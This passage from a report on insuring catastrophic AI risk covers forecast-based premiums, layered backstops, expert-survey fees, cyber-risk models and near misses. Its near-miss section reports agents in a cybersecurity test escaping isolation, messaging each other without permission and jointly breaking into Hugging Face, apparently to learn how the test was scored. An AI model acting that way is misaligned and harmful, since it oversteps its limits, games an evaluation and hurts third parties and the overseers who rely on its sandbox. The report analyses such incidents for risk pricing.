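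No insurer sells a single policy that would pay $1 billion if frontier AI caused a catastrophe, and current limits for AI cover are mostly in the tens of millions. Multiplying each reference class's rate on line by $1 billion gives a price for such a policy.

Expert forecasts take an extra step. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 2.13%. If the experts' risk is the same every year for 78 years, and 65% of the premium goes to claims:

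annual chance = 1 − (1 − 0.12)^(1/78) = 0.16%

premium = 0.16% × $1 billion / 0.65 = about $2.5 million

| Basis for the price | Rate on line | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism cover at O'Hare before September 2001 | 0.017% | $170,000 |
| Superforecasters' probability | 0.04% | $420,000 |
| Typical cyber policy | 0.05% to 0.5% | $500,000 to $5 million |
| AI experts' probability | 0.25% | $2.5 million |
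| Bank's fee for a stand-by loan | 0.25% to 0.5% | $2.5 million to $5 million |
| Highest nuclear quotation of 1959 | 0.61% | $6.1 million |
| Terrorism cover at O'Hare after September 2001 | 4.6% | $46 million |
| Insurers' likely price for AI catastrophe cover | 6% to 10% | $60 million to $100 million |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | 6.5% to 11.1% | $65 million to $111 million |

The highest price is more than 600 times the lowest. Even the nuclear figure depends on how an underwriter scales up the 1959 quotation, which was for $60 million of cover, with a lower price per million in the upper layers. If the pools had sold the next $940 million at their minimum of $1,000 per million, the full $1 billion of cover would have cost $1.3 million, about a fifth of the figure in the table.

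The expert figures probably understate the chance of a $1 billion loss, because an event can cost that much without killing a tenth of humanity, and such events must be more likely. The premium based on these figures also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the century. If the experts' 12% all fell in the next ten years, the premium would be about $20 million. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the median researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome within 100 years, which implies a premium of about $800,000 a year. An insurer could not pay claims in the worst of these outcomes, so forecasts of them are a strange basis for a premium.

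The stand-by loan fee includes no estimate of AI risk, so it makes sense only as a minimum. The prices in the bottom three rows include a charge for uncertainty as well as for the expected loss, because the sellers feared a loss they could not measure well.

### Who pays above the limit

A policy with a $1 billion limit would cover little of the risk. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected losses are:

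$10 million + $100 million + $1 billion = $1.11 billion a year

The policy would pay $1 billion in each case, so its expected payments are $11.1 million a year, or 1% of the total. The rest would fall on victims, the developer's shareholders and the government.

Trout and colleagues suggest that commercial insurers pay for losses first, then a mutual owned by the developers, then investors in catastrophe bonds, and finally the government. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends the bonds because capital markets have far more money than insurers. But the bonds are expensive because the issuer must hold the full sum in advance, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much about the risk, since investors know far less about it than the developers do.

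CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model and introduce it in stages. In return for backing private insurers, the government could charge premiums and set security requirements. Trout and colleagues add that private insurers could not run classified tests of what AI models can do with weapons or cyberattacks, but the government could share summary scores from them.

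Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, went further and proposed that the government indemnify developers directly. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. Nuclear operators once paid the government a fee based only on their reactor's power, so the fee gave them no reason to be more careful after the reactor was built. Trout would instead base the AI fee on computing power and a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

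The developers would have an obvious reason to understate the risk. The survey would therefore pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of them say that a disaster has more than a 1% annual chance, when they had predicted on average that only 15% would say so:

score for answering yes = ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69

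score for answering no = ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19

Trout's method of surveying experts rewards honesty most if most other respondents are honest. Trout would leave out a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The survey can reveal what experts believe, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. Neither a government nor an insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction.

### Models that combine many smaller classes

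Other researchers break a catastrophe into steps and find evidence for each one, as the Reactor Safety Study did with pumps and valves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for AI-assisted hacking. The researchers first estimated the risk of each scenario with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then chose measurable indicators of AI ability and estimated how a model's results on them would change the estimate for each step. For one scenario they ran a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts, and they also tried using language models in place of experts. They combined the estimates by simulating each scenario many times.

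Suppose skilled attackers make four serious attempts a year on a power grid, 5% of the attempts succeed, and 10% of the break-ins cause $1 billion of damage each. With help from a capable model, the attackers might make eight attempts a year and get in 10% of the time.

without AI: 4 × 5% × 10% = 2% a year

with AI: 8 × 10% × 10% = 8% a year

The AI adds six percentage points, or $60 million a year in expected losses if the developer has to pay for all of them. If each of the three figures for attacks with AI were double its true value, the correct result would be 1% rather than 8%.

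A model of this kind needs data on past attacks and the damage they did, the AI's test scores, and a way to convert those scores into a change in the attackers' success rate, which is the weakest input. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a similar method that relies mainly on two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, and on human or simulated experts to interpret the scores. A benchmark stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks.

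*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, highly publicised failure. It recommends Bayesian methods, which start from expert judgement and update it with each new evaluation. Credibility weighting works in much the same way but uses claims for the updates.

These models work best when people already cause the same harm without AI, because past cases then provide a baseline. An AI system that escapes its developer's control has no such baseline, so nearly every step in modelling it would depend on judgement.

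Insurers have begun to write AI scenarios. Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families, from copyright disputes and bad decisions to physical harm and supply chain failures. Their framework does not yet include estimates of how often each kind of event would happen or what it would cost, so an insurer can use it to check policy wording but not to set a rate. One of their examples is a model that Anthropic released in June 2026 and withdrew three days later under pressure from the US government. It was available again from 1 July. All the businesses that depended on the model would have lost it at the same time.

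Trout and colleagues want a scenario used for pricing to include a precise definition of the event, an estimate of the loss insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years, and an account of how claims would spread from one policy to others. That requires data on how many AI agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and tools, which nobody collects systematically. Agents from different companies could also set off chain reactions among themselves. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people in the world study this full-time.

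### Near misses as evidence

Nuclear regulators learn about meltdowns partly from near misses. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling, much as operators did at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, but they caught the problem in time. An analyst can estimate how likely each such event was to end in a meltdown and add up the probabilities. Ten events with a 2% chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, count as 0.2 of a meltdown, or one per 5,000 reactor-years.

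AI developers now have near misses too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

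METR found that the isolation failed and the agents acted together, so an underwriter should treat 700 copies of a model as closer to one risk than to 700. The effect on the premium is much less clear, because it depends on how close the break-in came to a catastrophe. If an event like this happened once a year and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, it would add $1 million a year to the expected loss. At 1 in 10, it would add $100 million. Analysts of reactor incidents can trace which safety systems were still working, but nobody can yet do the same for AI agents.

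Laux and colleagues mention that Anthropic has admitted similar incidents. Comparing developers by such reports could be misleading, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents, and calculating a rate also requires the number of tests that ended without trouble. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and think the law will have to require some disclosure.

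Near misses can also lead to legal costs. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under Trout's scheme, a claimant would not have to show carelessness, but a court might still have to decide whether the event "easily could have" caused a catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. If a near miss had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the damages would be $1 billion. Trout objects that courts would estimate these probabilities inconsistently, and that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. If courts adopted Weil's approach, insurers would have claims from near misses, but the size of each claim would still depend on a judge's or jury's estimate of the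 unknown probability of catastrophe.

### The cover that developers have

Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion limit in the illustration.

Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). It also disclosed that it had given uncapped indemnities and that the cost of insuring its directors and officers was rising. Its insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it is unclear whether it covered any. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026)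 adds that the losses might also be beyond insurers' expertise.

Anthropic's prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence about Anthropic's insurance, since a company selling shares has little reason to understate its own cover.

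Trout's mandate and the CSIS backstop are still proposals. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires them to buy insurance. By contrast, California requires a company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests even one driverless car.
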